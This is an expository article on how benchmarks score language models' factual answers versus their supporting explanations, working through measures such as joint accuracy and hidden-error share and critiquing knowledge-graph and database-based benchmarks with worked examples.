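# Scoring answers and scoring explanations in factual question answering by language models

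## What an answer-only score counts and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and then writes text in reply to a prompt. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, to measure how well models answer factual questions. A model's reply often includes both an answer and statements supporting it, such as a date or a chain of intermediate facts. Most benchmarks use answer-only evaluation, which grades only the final answer and counts a response as successful if that answer matches the reference. Explanation-level evaluation also grades the supporting statements.

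Answer and explanation scores can disagree about the same response. Carl XVI Gustaf has been king of Sweden since September 1973. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model names him correctly as the current monarch but gets the start of his reign wrong. An answer-only grader compares only the name with the reference, so it marks the response correct. It would give the same score to a response with the right name and the right date, or to one with the name alone.

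### How benchmarks grade an answer

The oldest method, exact match, checks whether the response contains the same string of characters as the reference. This works when a correct answer has only one likely wording. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. In ordinary language, that set contains too many paraphrases to list.

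Multiple choice avoids the problem by printing one correct option among several wrong ones, so the grader only has to compare letters. Chandak and colleagues instead recommend answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second language model, given the reference answer, decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. They measured how closely each method agreed with rule-based grades on hard competition mathematics, using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A small matching model scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. DeepSeek v3, a large model, scored 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without the reference answer.

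So answer-only grading has become quite accurate at its own job. That job ends at the final answer, however good the matcher.

### Four combinations and four numbers

Answer and explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four kinds of response. Here is an invented set of 100 responses from one model:

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 60 | 15 | 75 |
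| **Answer wrong** | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Answer accuracy (A) is the share of responses whose final answer is correct. Joint accuracy is the share in which both the final answer and the checked part of the explanation are correct.

- Answer accuracy = (60 + 15) / 100 = 75%
- Joint accuracy = 60 / 100 = 60%
- Gap = answer accuracy − joint accuracy = 15 percentage points
- Hidden-error share = gap / answer accuracy = 15 / 75 = 20%

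The gap is a share of all responses, while the hidden-error share is a share of the correct answers only. Here, one in five correct answers fails the check on its explanation. Models with the same gap can have very different hidden-error shares. Suppose a weaker model has an answer accuracy of 30% and a joint accuracy of 15%. Its gap is also 15 points, but half of its correct answers come with a faulty explanation.

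To compute the gap exactly, a grader has to know which explanation went with which answer. Scoring answers and explanations separately and subtracting the averages gives only a lower limit. In the table, 75 answers and 65 explanations are right, a difference of 10 points. The gap is actually 15 points, because 15 right answers have bad explanations, and the subtraction offsets five of these with the five wrong answers that have good explanations.

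For *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written mathematics solutions, annotators looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were correct. They found these hidden errors in 3.5% of such solutions to school word problems (the GSM8K set), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The gap between answer and explanation scores would mean little here, because the benchmark includes equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers by design, which fixes answer accuracy at 50%. The solutions also come from models of 2024, so the rise in hidden errors with problem difficulty probably deserves more weight today than the exact percentages.

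The hidden-error share also depends on what a grader accepts as a right explanation. *PertReason* (2026), a benchmark on how cells respond to perturbations, reports counts for all four combinations of right and wrong answers and explanations. After training on examples, a small model produced 20,454 responses with both parts right and 836 with a right answer and a failing explanation, a hidden-error share of 3.9%. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, lowered the share to 1.6%. An explanation passes this benchmark's test if its links form a connected path and include at least half of the expected links. Kim and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires every date the question calls for to be correct and counts a missing date as wrong. Hidden-error shares from different benchmarks are hard to compare unless the benchmarks apply the same standard to explanations.

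Answer-only scoring gives no credit to a response with a right explanation and a wrong answer, the lower left cell of the table. Such responses do occur. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), an analysis of GPT-4's mistakes on questions from the US medical licensing examination, describes responses in which GPT-4 committed to a wrong option early, then discussed the options soundly and factually, but never corrected its choice.

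### Ways to a right answer without good reasons

Recall is the most common way to answer factual questions, and there is nothing wrong with it in itself. Nobody can derive the name of Sweden's king from first principles. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model, or a person, either knows the label "appeal to ignorance" or does not. Current models know a great deal this way. In tests for *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 92.7% of a sample of public figures. Among those it recognised, it gave the right age for 97.1%, the right occupation for 92.6% and the right country of residence for 87.2%. A model's memory is uneven even for one well-known person, so it can easily recall the fact that answers a question and get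 wrong the fact it offers in support.

A model can recall an answer and then make up the reasons for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines post-hoc reasoning as cases in which the model's answer is settled before its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before or with the answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise specific wrong answers to questions they could already answer, then asked the questions again. The models sometimes gave the planted answer with reasoning that led up to it. This happened more often in smaller models and in models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's output. Because the planted answers were false, the experiment shows that models can write a justification to fit a memorised answer, but it does not measure how often they do so when the memorised answer is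 correct.

A model can also answer correctly by using cues in the wording of the question. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling her birthplace or guessing from her Swedish-looking name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 correct completions by the old model GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 of them were likely to rest on surface cues. Their filters detect whether a cue was available, such as a name typical of the country in question, but not whether the model used it. An answer-only score marks the answer correct whether the model recalled it or guessed it from a cue.

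Errors can also cancel. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, describe a model that makes two compensating arithmetic mistakes and reaches the reference answer. The same can happen with facts. Carl XVI Gustaf was born in April 1946 and became king at 27. A model that puts his birth in April 1947 and his accession in September 1974 will also get 27, although both dates are wrong.

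A single bad rule can also produce a correct answer when the numbers happen to suit it. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of schoolwork rather than of models' own answers, describes students who work out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which a right answer hid a misunderstanding, which suggests that how much an answer-only score misses depends heavily on the values chosen for the question.

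### Guessing among options

When the options are printed, a model may also be able to pick the correct one without working anything out. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used examination benchmark where chance gives 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where chance gives 10%. These scores measure how well the correct answer can be predicted from the options alone. Models that do see the question don't necessarily use this information.

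Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, studied what models write when given answer options. They gave five models from 2024 or earlier 300 arithmetic word problems and 300 deduction problems, each in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. A program graded the selections, and trained students graded the reasoning by hand, accepting it only if every step was correct. Apart from spot checks, each output had one grader, so the study does not measure how closely two people would agree on the reasoning grades.

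In the study, Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, made the right selection but gave wrong reasoning in 96% of its flawed outputs on true-or-false arithmetic. An output counts as flawed if the selection, the reasoning or both are wrong. The 96% is therefore not a share of all Gemma's outputs or of its right answers.

The study's accuracy figures make it possible to work out the rest. When the correct reply was "True", Gemma selected correctly on 295 of the 300 problems and reasoned correctly on 171. That leaves 129 outputs with wrong reasoning, of which at most five can also have had a wrong selection. So at least 124 right selections came with wrong reasoning, and 124 out of 129 is the 96%. As a share of all outputs, which is the gap, the same 124 responses come to 41 percentage points. As a share of right selections, the hidden-error share, they come to 42%. (The paper's text attaches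 the 96% to items whose correct reply was "False", while the caption of its chart has "True". Only "True" is possible: on the "False" items Gemma selected wrongly 270 times out of 300, and a flawed output could hardly have a right selection 96% of the time.)

That drop from 295 correct selections to 30 shows that Gemma tended to choose "True" whatever the arithmetic, so its score depended on whether "True" was correct. Song and colleagues noticed that models often chose an answer before solving the problem, so they added an instruction to solve it first. The difference between Gemma's accuracy on "True" and "False" items then shrank from 88 percentage points to 13.

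In the same study, answer-only scoring also produced large errors in the other direction. On multiple-choice arithmetic where the correct option was always "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 240 of 300 problems but selected the correct option on only 50. At least 190 responses therefore had sound reasoning and a wrong answer. In such cases, models often chose the option nearest to the number they had just computed. An answer-only score makes Gemma look much better at arithmetic than it was, and GPT-3.5 much worse.

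### Four questions about an explanation

"The explanation is wrong" can mean several things, and much of the literature runs them together. It helps to ask four separate questions.

*Are the stated facts true?* The Swedish response fails this test. Someone with a reliable source can check the facts without knowing anything about the model.

Whether the facts in an explanation support the answer is a separate question from whether they are true. "Stockholm is the capital of Sweden" is true but gives no reason to think that Carl XVI Gustaf is the king. The statement that he took the throne in 1983 and still reigns would support the answer if it were true, but he took the throne in 1973.

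A claim in an explanation is required if the explanation does not support the answer without it, and incidental if the answer does not depend on it. One of Kim and colleagues' questions is which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer. The claim that his last day in office was 1 January 2019 is required, because without it nothing connects him to the question. A remark that he had earlier been vice-president would be incidental.

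The Swedish example is less clear by this standard, because a wrong start date does not show that the answer lacked support. Who reigns now depends on whether a reign has ended, and Carl XVI Gustaf would be the current king whether he had started in 1973 or in 1983. Kim and colleagues check the start date because their prompt tells the model to supply one. A wrong date is still an error, and a reader may well repeat it.

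An explanation is faithful to the process if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is independent of truth. A model that recalls a king's name and looks for a date afterwards may find the right date, and its explanation will then be true even though the date played no part in producing the answer. A model that computes an age of 27 from two false dates may be reporting exactly what it did. Nwadike and colleagues keep the two properties apart for this reason, and call steps *valid* when they are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. To find out what produced an answer, researchers have to run experiments in which they change a step or a piece of evidence and see whether the answer changes, because checking facts against a source cannot show this.

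Authors use "faithful" for more than one of these properties. Shukla and colleagues propose a "faithfulness" score for mathematics with separate components for whether the steps are correct, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer changes when someone alters a step. They state that the score measures agreement within the written transcript, not the model's internal computation. Their paper sets out a framework and has no results yet, but it makes the useful point that an ordinary average can hide a complete failure on one component. If three components score 0.9 and a fourth scores zero, the average is still about 0.68. They use a geometric mean instead, which falls towards zero with its weakest component. Joint accuracy is similarly strict, since a right answer gets no partial credit if its explanation fails.

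### The case for grading the answer alone

Given all this, one might wonder why anybody still reports answer accuracy by itself. There are good reasons.

Scoring only answers is cheaper than scoring explanations. Song and colleagues kept to 300 problems per set partly because people had to read all the reasoning. A program or a small matching model can grade thousands of short answers, and Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching, even with a large matching model, cost no more than running the same benchmarks as multiple choice. Answer grades are also more objective. On questions with a single correct answer, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as closely as the humans agreed with each other. To grade an explanation, someone must first decide which statements count, how precise a date has to be and how to treat omissions, and each decision affects the score.

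Answer accuracy is also easier to compare across models. It applies equally to a model that explains at length and one that replies in two words. To compute an explanation-level score, an evaluator has to get both models to explain, usually with a special prompt, so the score partly measures how well each model follows that prompt.

Answer accuracy measures something people want. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes it as a direct measure of whether a system solves a task, but a limited one because it leaves open how the system got there. Someone filling in a crossword needs the king's name but not the year. For that person, the invented model above is right 75% of the time, and its joint accuracy of 60% doesn't matter.

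The case against answer-only scoring is that other uses require more than a correct final answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue that final answers give developers very little help in tracing why a model succeeds or fails. They add that in teaching, or in software agents that act on intermediate results, one false step can do damage even when the final answer is right. For example, a student who asks about the Swedish monarchy may remember a wrong date from the explanation along with the correct name.

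Some of the faults described above can be fixed without grading the explanation. Free-form questions remove the options that a model could guess among. A true-or-false test with equal numbers of true and false statements would have given Gemma 54% instead of 98%, close to the rate at which it reasoned correctly. Asking for (−5) − (−8) as well as (−8) − (−5) exposes the bad rule. Better questions are easy to write and should probably come first. But they don't help with the response about the Swedish king, whose name is correct in any format, so a grader has to check the date to find the error.

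## Multi-step questions checked against a knowledge graph

Checking when a reign began takes a single lookup, but many questions need several facts, each leading to the next. Researchers call these multi-hop questions. To say when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, a model first has to identify the singer as Thom Yorke. A grader can check that specific step, which can be wrong even when the final answer is right.

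### Marking the supporting sentences

The Radiohead example comes from *HotpotQA* (2018), in which Yang, Qi and colleagues collected about 113,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers marked the sentences that supported each answer, and a system had to return both the answer and those sentences. Joint exact match gives a point only if the answer and the whole set of sentences match the reference. With ten paragraphs to read, the baseline system matched 45.46% of answers but had a joint score of 12.04%.

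Strict matching may account for much of that gap. When Yang and colleagues compared one crowd worker with several others, the joint score was only 52.30%, partly because people disagreed about which sentences support the answer. The joint score can still separate systems with similar answer scores. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) lists two systems with answer scores of 49.48% and 49.67% but joint scores of 22.28% and 14.56%.

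A system can pick the right sentences without connecting them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about which country became independent in the year the cold war started. If only one sentence mentions a country's independence, a system can answer "India" without finding out when the cold war began. To measure this "disconnected reasoning", they hid each supporting fact in turn and checked whether the more confident of the two answers was still right. XLNet, a large model of the time, had an answer score of 71.9 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Only 17.5 of those points depended on connecting the facts. The test is unfair to models that learned the hidden fact in training, and this is a serious problem when testing today's models.

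Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, asked three systems 1,000 questions and then asked each step as a separate sub-question. One system correctly answered "1999" to a question about a Guns N' Roses promo for an Arnold Schwarzenegger film, but named the wrong film when asked which one it was. The systems failed at least one sub-question for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. More lenient answer matching lowers this to between 38% and 49%.

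Sub-questions test what a system can do when asked separately. They don't grade the explanation it gave with its original answer.

### Triples, paths and the Bieber family

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) grade the explanation itself in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Sweden, head of state, Carl XVI Gustaf). A path is a chain of triples in which each triple starts at the entity where the previous one ends.

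Their example question asks who Justin Bieber's brother is. The graph contains this path:

Justin Bieber → *child of* → Jeremy Bieber → *father of* → Jaxon Bieber

A model that writes "Justin Bieber is the child of Jeremy Bieber" and "Jeremy Bieber is the father of Jaxon Bieber" has followed the path, so its explanation passes. But the path doesn't quite prove the answer, because the same two relations also lead from Justin to his half-sister Jazmyn and back to Justin himself. The reference answer has to rule both out.

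The procedure works like this:

1. The prompt includes five worked examples, so that the model writes numbered steps and then its answer in a fixed format.
2. A program converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts sentences with similar meanings close together. It does the same for every triple in the graph and finds the ten triples nearest to the step.
3. The program scores those ten triples and keeps the best one. The score is (similarity + head match + tail match) / 3, where the two matches measure how fully the entities' names appear in the step.
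4. A score below 0.7 counts as a factual error.
5. Each triple must start where the previous one ended. Otherwise the explanation is incoherent.
6. The path must end at the correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues call an explanation that passes "faithful", but the procedure tests only whether it is valid.

Under the scoring formula, the relation a step states between two entities hardly affects whether it passes. A step that names both entities in full gets 1 for each match, so it passes with any similarity above 0.1. In one of the paper's case studies, a model wrote that Rihanna was raised in Barbados, and the program matched this to a triple about her nationality. A false statement about the right two entities could pass in the same way.

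True statements can also fail. If one entity's name is entirely missing, the score can't exceed 0.67, however accurate the step is. Even a partial match may not be enough. In another case study, a model correctly wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut, but the graph lists the place only as "Easton", the town in Connecticut where she died. The step scored 0.57 and counted as an error.

### What the six models scored

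Nguyen and colleagues used 1,421 questions from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and 1,813 from GrailQA, all of which need at least two steps. Both datasets are built on Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. They tested six models: Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 14B, Vicuna 33B, LLaMA2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo). These models are now very old, so the scores are poor evidence about current models, but the method and its problems are of more lasting interest.

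On average, the answer score was 15.76 points above the reasoning score on CWQ and 16.44 points above it on GrailQA. These are differences between F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and precision here excludes refusals and badly formatted replies. The table below instead computes the gap and the hidden-error share from the recall figures in the paper's appendix, which are shares of all responses.

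| Model | CWQ answer accuracy | CWQ joint accuracy | CWQ gap | CWQ hidden-error share | GrailQA answer accuracy | GrailQA joint accuracy | GrailQA gap | GrailQA hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 24.6% | 11.0 | 31% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 13.9 | 87% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.4% | 16.9% | 11.5 | 40% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 10.1 | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 36.4% | 24.7% | 11.7 | 32% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 14.7 | 89% |
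| Vicuna 33B | 42.3% | 15.1% | 27.2 | 64% | 17.2% | 0.9% | 16.3 | 95% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.3% | 33.6% | 15.7 | 32% | 21.6% | 2.8% | 18.8 | 87% |
| ChatGPT | 48.2% | 35.9% | 12.3 | 26% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 17.8 | 82% |

The reasoning score in the table is treated as joint accuracy because the published algorithm passes a path only if the answer is also correct. There is some doubt about this because the paper classifies the Rihanna case as correct reasoning with an incorrect answer, since the reference answer was Saint Michael Parish, which is in Barbados. If the researchers counted such cases as valid, the true gaps are larger than those in the table.

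Factual errors were the most common reason explanations failed on both datasets. GrailQA had a larger share of explanations in which one step did not connect to the next. Some explanations passed both checks but still reached a wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge if a ready-made path was valid, given the question and its answer. The invalid paths had wrong entities, shuffled steps or reasoning from a different question. ChatGPT was right 89.86% of the time and LLaMA2 77.96%. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that models have knowledge of valid reasoning.

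This conclusion is much too generous to LLaMA2. The score is an average over four kinds of path, three of them invalid, so a model that rejected every path would score 75%. LLaMA2 came close to doing that, accepting only 18.79% of the valid paths. ChatGPT accepted 70.27% of them and rejected at least 93% of each invalid kind, so the conclusion holds for ChatGPT.

### Do bigger models have bigger gaps?

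One of the paper's main findings is that the gap widens as models get larger. The paper suggests that a larger model may recall the answer directly, without needing to reason its way to it.

On GrailQA, the F1 gaps broadly rise with model size, from 11.72 points for Qwen 7B to 19.52 for ChatGPT. They don't on CWQ, where ChatGPT's gap was 12.72 points, slightly below Qwen 14B's 13.01 and Qwen 7B's 13.14. Vicuna's CWQ gap was by far the largest at 28.58 points, and without it the average falls from 15.76 to about 13.2. ChatGPT's place in the size ordering is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not confirmed the paper's figure of 175 billion parameters.

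Even the GrailQA trend is less informative than it looks. Every model's joint accuracy on GrailQA is close to zero, so the gap nearly equals answer accuracy, and a model that gets more answers right will almost automatically have a larger gap.

The hidden-error share avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers. ChatGPT, the largest model, had the lowest share on both datasets. Its explanations failed the check for 26% of its correct answers on CWQ and 82% on GrailQA. That ranking is close to the opposite of what the paper's finding suggests.

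Whether larger models skip the reasoning is a question about process, which a graph cannot settle.

The paper also reports that better prompting improves explanations. ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ rose from 37.13 to 38.60 when the worked examples included a plan of the relations to follow, and to 40.73 when the model had four attempts at each question. But the last score reflects the best performance across the four attempts, and taking the best of several tries tends to raise a score even if the explanations are no better on average.

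### What a failed path shows

The paper's examples show why a hidden-error share of 26% does not mean that a quarter of the correct answers came with false statements.

One question asks for the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado. The model wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989 and that Brazil is the country where people used it, then answered "Brazilian real". Both statements are true and the answer is correct, but the explanation fails because it omits a required claim, that Brazil now uses the real.

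*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of errors in multi-hop reasoning, has a separate category for such shortcuts, in which every stated step is correct but some are missing. A grader should distinguish them from false statements, since the cruzado explanation contains nothing false.

The rule about connected steps can reject a good explanation. One of the five worked examples in the prompt asks about the sisters in the group Mary Mary. Its explanation lists first Tina Campbell and then Erica Campbell as members of the group. Both steps start from Mary Mary, but the rule requires the second to start from Tina Campbell. A model that copied this example faithfully would fail unless the graph stores one of the facts in the opposite direction.

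Nguyen and colleagues compared their program with human judgement. Two doctoral students familiar with knowledge graphs graded 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. The program passed 83.88% of the explanations that the students accepted. The students accepted 95.42% of the explanations that the program passed and about 14% of those it failed.

These are decent results for an automatic check, but the errors are large enough to affect the gap. If the same rates hold for all of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, its joint accuracy would rise from 36% to about 41%, and the gap could shrink from 12 points to about 7.

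The students' check was also limited because they had to mark a step as wrong if its entities or relation were missing from the reference paths, or if the path did not link them. So they were checking whether the program applied the reference correctly. Like the program, they would mark a true statement as wrong if the reference lacked it.

### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

Knowledge graphs omit many true facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a complete graph, but the one they used was far from complete. Freebase has about 126 million triples, and to make the search manageable they combined only the parts that the datasets' own queries returned. A model that explained a correct answer by another valid route could therefore fail the check because a triple it needed was in Freebase but not in the reduced graph.

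This matters most for GrailQA, where the reasoning scores ran from about 1% to 4%. I doubt that ChatGPT gave acceptable explanations for only one in six of its correct answers. Some explanations were surely bad, but nobody checked a sample by hand, so we can't tell how many failed because of missing triples, poor text matching or the rule about connected steps. I would not treat the GrailQA figures as a measure of how often models explain correct answers badly.

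The datasets have errors too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues inspected more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 such datasets for *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025). They judged 49.33% of 300 sampled CWQ pairs and 30% of 60 sampled GrailQA pairs to be correct. Because the GrailQA sample is small, the share of correct pairs in the full dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%, which is low even at the upper end.

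Some of the errors are plain mistakes, such as one dataset's answer of "2005" to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Other errors are omissions, where a question has several good answers and the dataset lists only one. Answers also go out of date. A question about the current president of Peru has Ollanta Humala as its answer, although he left office in 2016. Graphs that attach dates to their triples can help with outdated answers.

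Wrong reference answers mainly lower answer accuracy. If the reference answer for Peru's president is wrong, a model that names the actual president is marked wrong, and its response isn't counted among the matching answers that lack a valid path. Wrong reference answers may therefore help explain why ChatGPT matched only 22% of GrailQA's answers, but not why so few of the matching answers had a valid path.

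A false triple, by contrast, can make a false explanation pass. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tests checks that look for contradictions within the facts taken from a graph. Such a check can use other paths to judge a fact only if one of them joins the same two entities, and few facts have such a path. The researchers also planted false facts in the graph, which led to undetected wrong answers for 43.1% of the affected questions in WebQSP, the dataset from which CWQ was built, and for 97.9% in CLUTRR, a test of family relations. Databases with rules about which values determine others offer a stricter reference, but they too can contain false entries.

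### Tests on newer models

More recent work also checks intermediate steps but takes its reference from a different source. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from triples in Wikidata, another public knowledge graph, and builds 967 four-step questions that people then checked and corrected. One asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968. To answer it, a model has to identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his home country as Ireland, work out that the number is 35, and identify the party as Fine Gael.

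GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the right option for 71% to 73% of the full questions when they wrote out their reasoning. Gu and colleagues also asked for each step separately, supplying the correct answers to the earlier steps. The three models got 92% to 96% on each of the first three steps and 78% to 80% on the last. Across the models tested, when a model got all four steps of a question right separately, it answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without writing out its reasoning.

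*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's own chain of entities with a reference chain. Like the sub-question test of 2020, this method measures the steps separately from the explanation. The 10,130 questions draw on tables, text and parts of Wikidata, with some entities replaced by false ones. For example, a passage about London might place it in the USA. A model that relies on memory will then depart from the reference chain. Even the strongest of the 14 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, had limited chain accuracy. The test measures whether a model follows the material it is given. Because a model that correctly puts London in the United Kingdom loses the point, the test can't show whether the explanation is true.

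*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels individual reasoning steps, reports that 49.5% of explanations with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. Like the 96% for Gemma, this is a share of the flawed responses, not a hidden-error share.

The best recent evidence on the hidden-error share, with people as the graders, comes from Chu, Damm and colleagues' *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model 866 questions, along with all the necessary evidence. Two people graded each of the 2,598 responses, and a third settled disagreements. An explanation counted as reliable if the evidence supported every step, the steps addressed the question, and together they established the model's answer.

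Answer accuracy was 81.4%, and 73.7% of the responses had reliable explanations, a gap of 7.7 percentage points. Since the evidence for each question allows only one answer, a reliable explanation should always lead to a correct answer. The hidden-error share is therefore about 9.5%, or roughly 200 of 2,114 correct answers. This is far below the shares in the 2024 study. The models here were newer, but the difference can't be attributed to better models alone, because they were also given the evidence, and people judged the explanations without requiring them to match a fixed path.

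The same study contains failures that checking individual triples would miss. Asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first, Qwen3-8B correctly identified both directors and their birth years. It stated that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier, but then answered *Please Give*. An answer-only score catches this mistake.

In 145 responses, every step had support, but the explanation either addressed the wrong question or did not establish the answer given. Chu, Damm and colleagues ran three automatic tools that compare claims with evidence, set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the reliable explanations. The best tool caught 11.0% of the 145 responses. A separate model given only the question and the explanation did much better on explanations that addressed the wrong question, catching 66.7% of them.

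## Expected reasons derived from database rules

A grader that matches every step to a graph can reject a sound explanation because its steps differ from the graph's. *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) checks for a single fact instead. Its questions are built from database tables whose rules fix one value, such as a film's title, that a good explanation should mention. A program then searches the explanation for that value.

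### From a table to a question

A relational database stores facts in tables. Each row describes one thing, and each column holds one kind of fact about it:

| Title | Release year | Star | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 1997 | Leonardo DiCaprio | James Cameron |
| Avatar | 2009 | CCH Pounder | James Cameron |

A functional dependency is a rule that the values in some columns fix the value in another. Written X → Y, it means that any two rows with the same values in X also have the same value in Y. The benchmark's film table follows this rule:

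release year, star, director → title

So 1997, Leonardo DiCaprio and James Cameron together lead to *Titanic* and to no other film. Oh and colleagues turn the row into a test item in three steps:

1. A template puts the three values on the left of the rule into a question: is there a film from 1997 that stars Leonardo DiCaprio and has James Cameron as its director?
2. The correct answer is "yes", because the row exists.
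3. The value on the right, *Titanic*, must appear in the explanation.

The model is prompted to answer yes or no and explain why, or to answer "unsure" if it doesn't know. A "yes" alone can be a guess, but a model that also names *Titanic* has very probably identified the right film.

The benchmark covers four other subjects, each with its own rule:

- nationality, club, shirt number → soccer player
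- latitude, longitude → airport
- song title, release year → artist
- author, month and year of publication → book title

The soccer rule applies only to 2019, because players change clubs and numbers. Kim and colleagues later extended the method to include rules that hold at each moment, even though the value can change over time.

Longer questions need a foreign key, which is a column whose values refer to rows in another table. The film table's director column refers to a table of directors and their birth years, and the database requires every director in the first table to appear in the second. Joining the two tables chains their rules, so a film determines its director and the director determines a birth year. The question might be whether the director of *Titanic* was born in the 1950s. The answer is yes, and the explanation should contain both "James Cameron" and "1954". Each rule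 allows only one value, so this chain avoids the problem with the Bieber path, which led to three different people.

The benchmark also has multiple-choice questions, which name a film or airport and ask which of two to four statements about it is false. For these questions, the explanation should give the correct value in place of the false one.

### Four measures and a filter

Oh and colleagues report answer accuracy (A) and joint accuracy (their AR), with the expected value as the checked part of the explanation. They also report two other measures:

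- Rationale accuracy (R) is the share of responses whose explanation contains the expected value.
- The hallucination rate (H) is 1 − A − M, where M is the share of responses in which the model admits that it doesn't know.

Despite its name, H does not depend on the explanation. GPT-3.5 had an H of 5% on book questions, although 65% of its responses had the right answer without the right title. A model can also get a low H by declining to answer. Gemini-Pro's H on books was 1% because it was unsure about 99% of the questions. The meaning of "hallucination" is also disputed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) reserves the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or prompt, and treats a mismatch with the world as a separate problem of factuality. Under that definition, the wrong answers measured by H may or may not be hallucinations.

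Oh and colleagues exclude from their main results anything the model doesn't know, since a failure on an unknown book is weak evidence of how the model explains what it does know. To apply this filter, they ask the model whether it knows the book and whether each detail is right. They count the book as known only if the model replies "yes".

This is a weak filter, because a model can say "yes" without knowing anything. Mistral 7B passed it for 1,496 of the 1,500 airports and then named almost none of them. Gemini-Pro passed it for 1,485 of the 1,500 books, though it was nearly always unsure about them. The filter also gives each model a different set of questions, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

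### Right answers without the expected fact

The following results are for questions whose correct answer is "yes":

| Subject | GPT-3.5 answer accuracy | GPT-3.5 joint accuracy | GPT-3.5 hidden-error share | GPT-4 answer accuracy | GPT-4 joint accuracy | GPT-4 hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 85% | 80% | 6% | 65% | 64% | 2% |
| Soccer | 35% | 24% | 31% | 47% | 41% | 13% |
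| Airports | 13% | 1% | 92% | 68% | 20% | 71% |
| Songs | 58% | 34% | 41% | 83% | 68% | 18% |
| Books | 77% | 12% | 84% | 41% | 19% | 54% |

In these older models, how often a correct answer came with a correct reason depended on the subject. When GPT-3.5 correctly said that a film existed, it nearly always named it, but it usually didn't give the right title for a book. The same happened with GPT-4 and airports. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was an airport at one pair of coordinates, but called it Nosara Airport, while the database lists it as Catsa Airport.

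The filter does not explain these gaps. With every question included, GPT-3.5 scored 71% on answers about books and 10% jointly, and GPT-4 scored 61% on answers about airports and 9% jointly.

As with the cruzado explanation, though, a model can fail this check by omitting a fact rather than stating a false one. The prompt does not require a title, so a model that writes "Yes, this author published a book that month" fails just as one that invents a title does.

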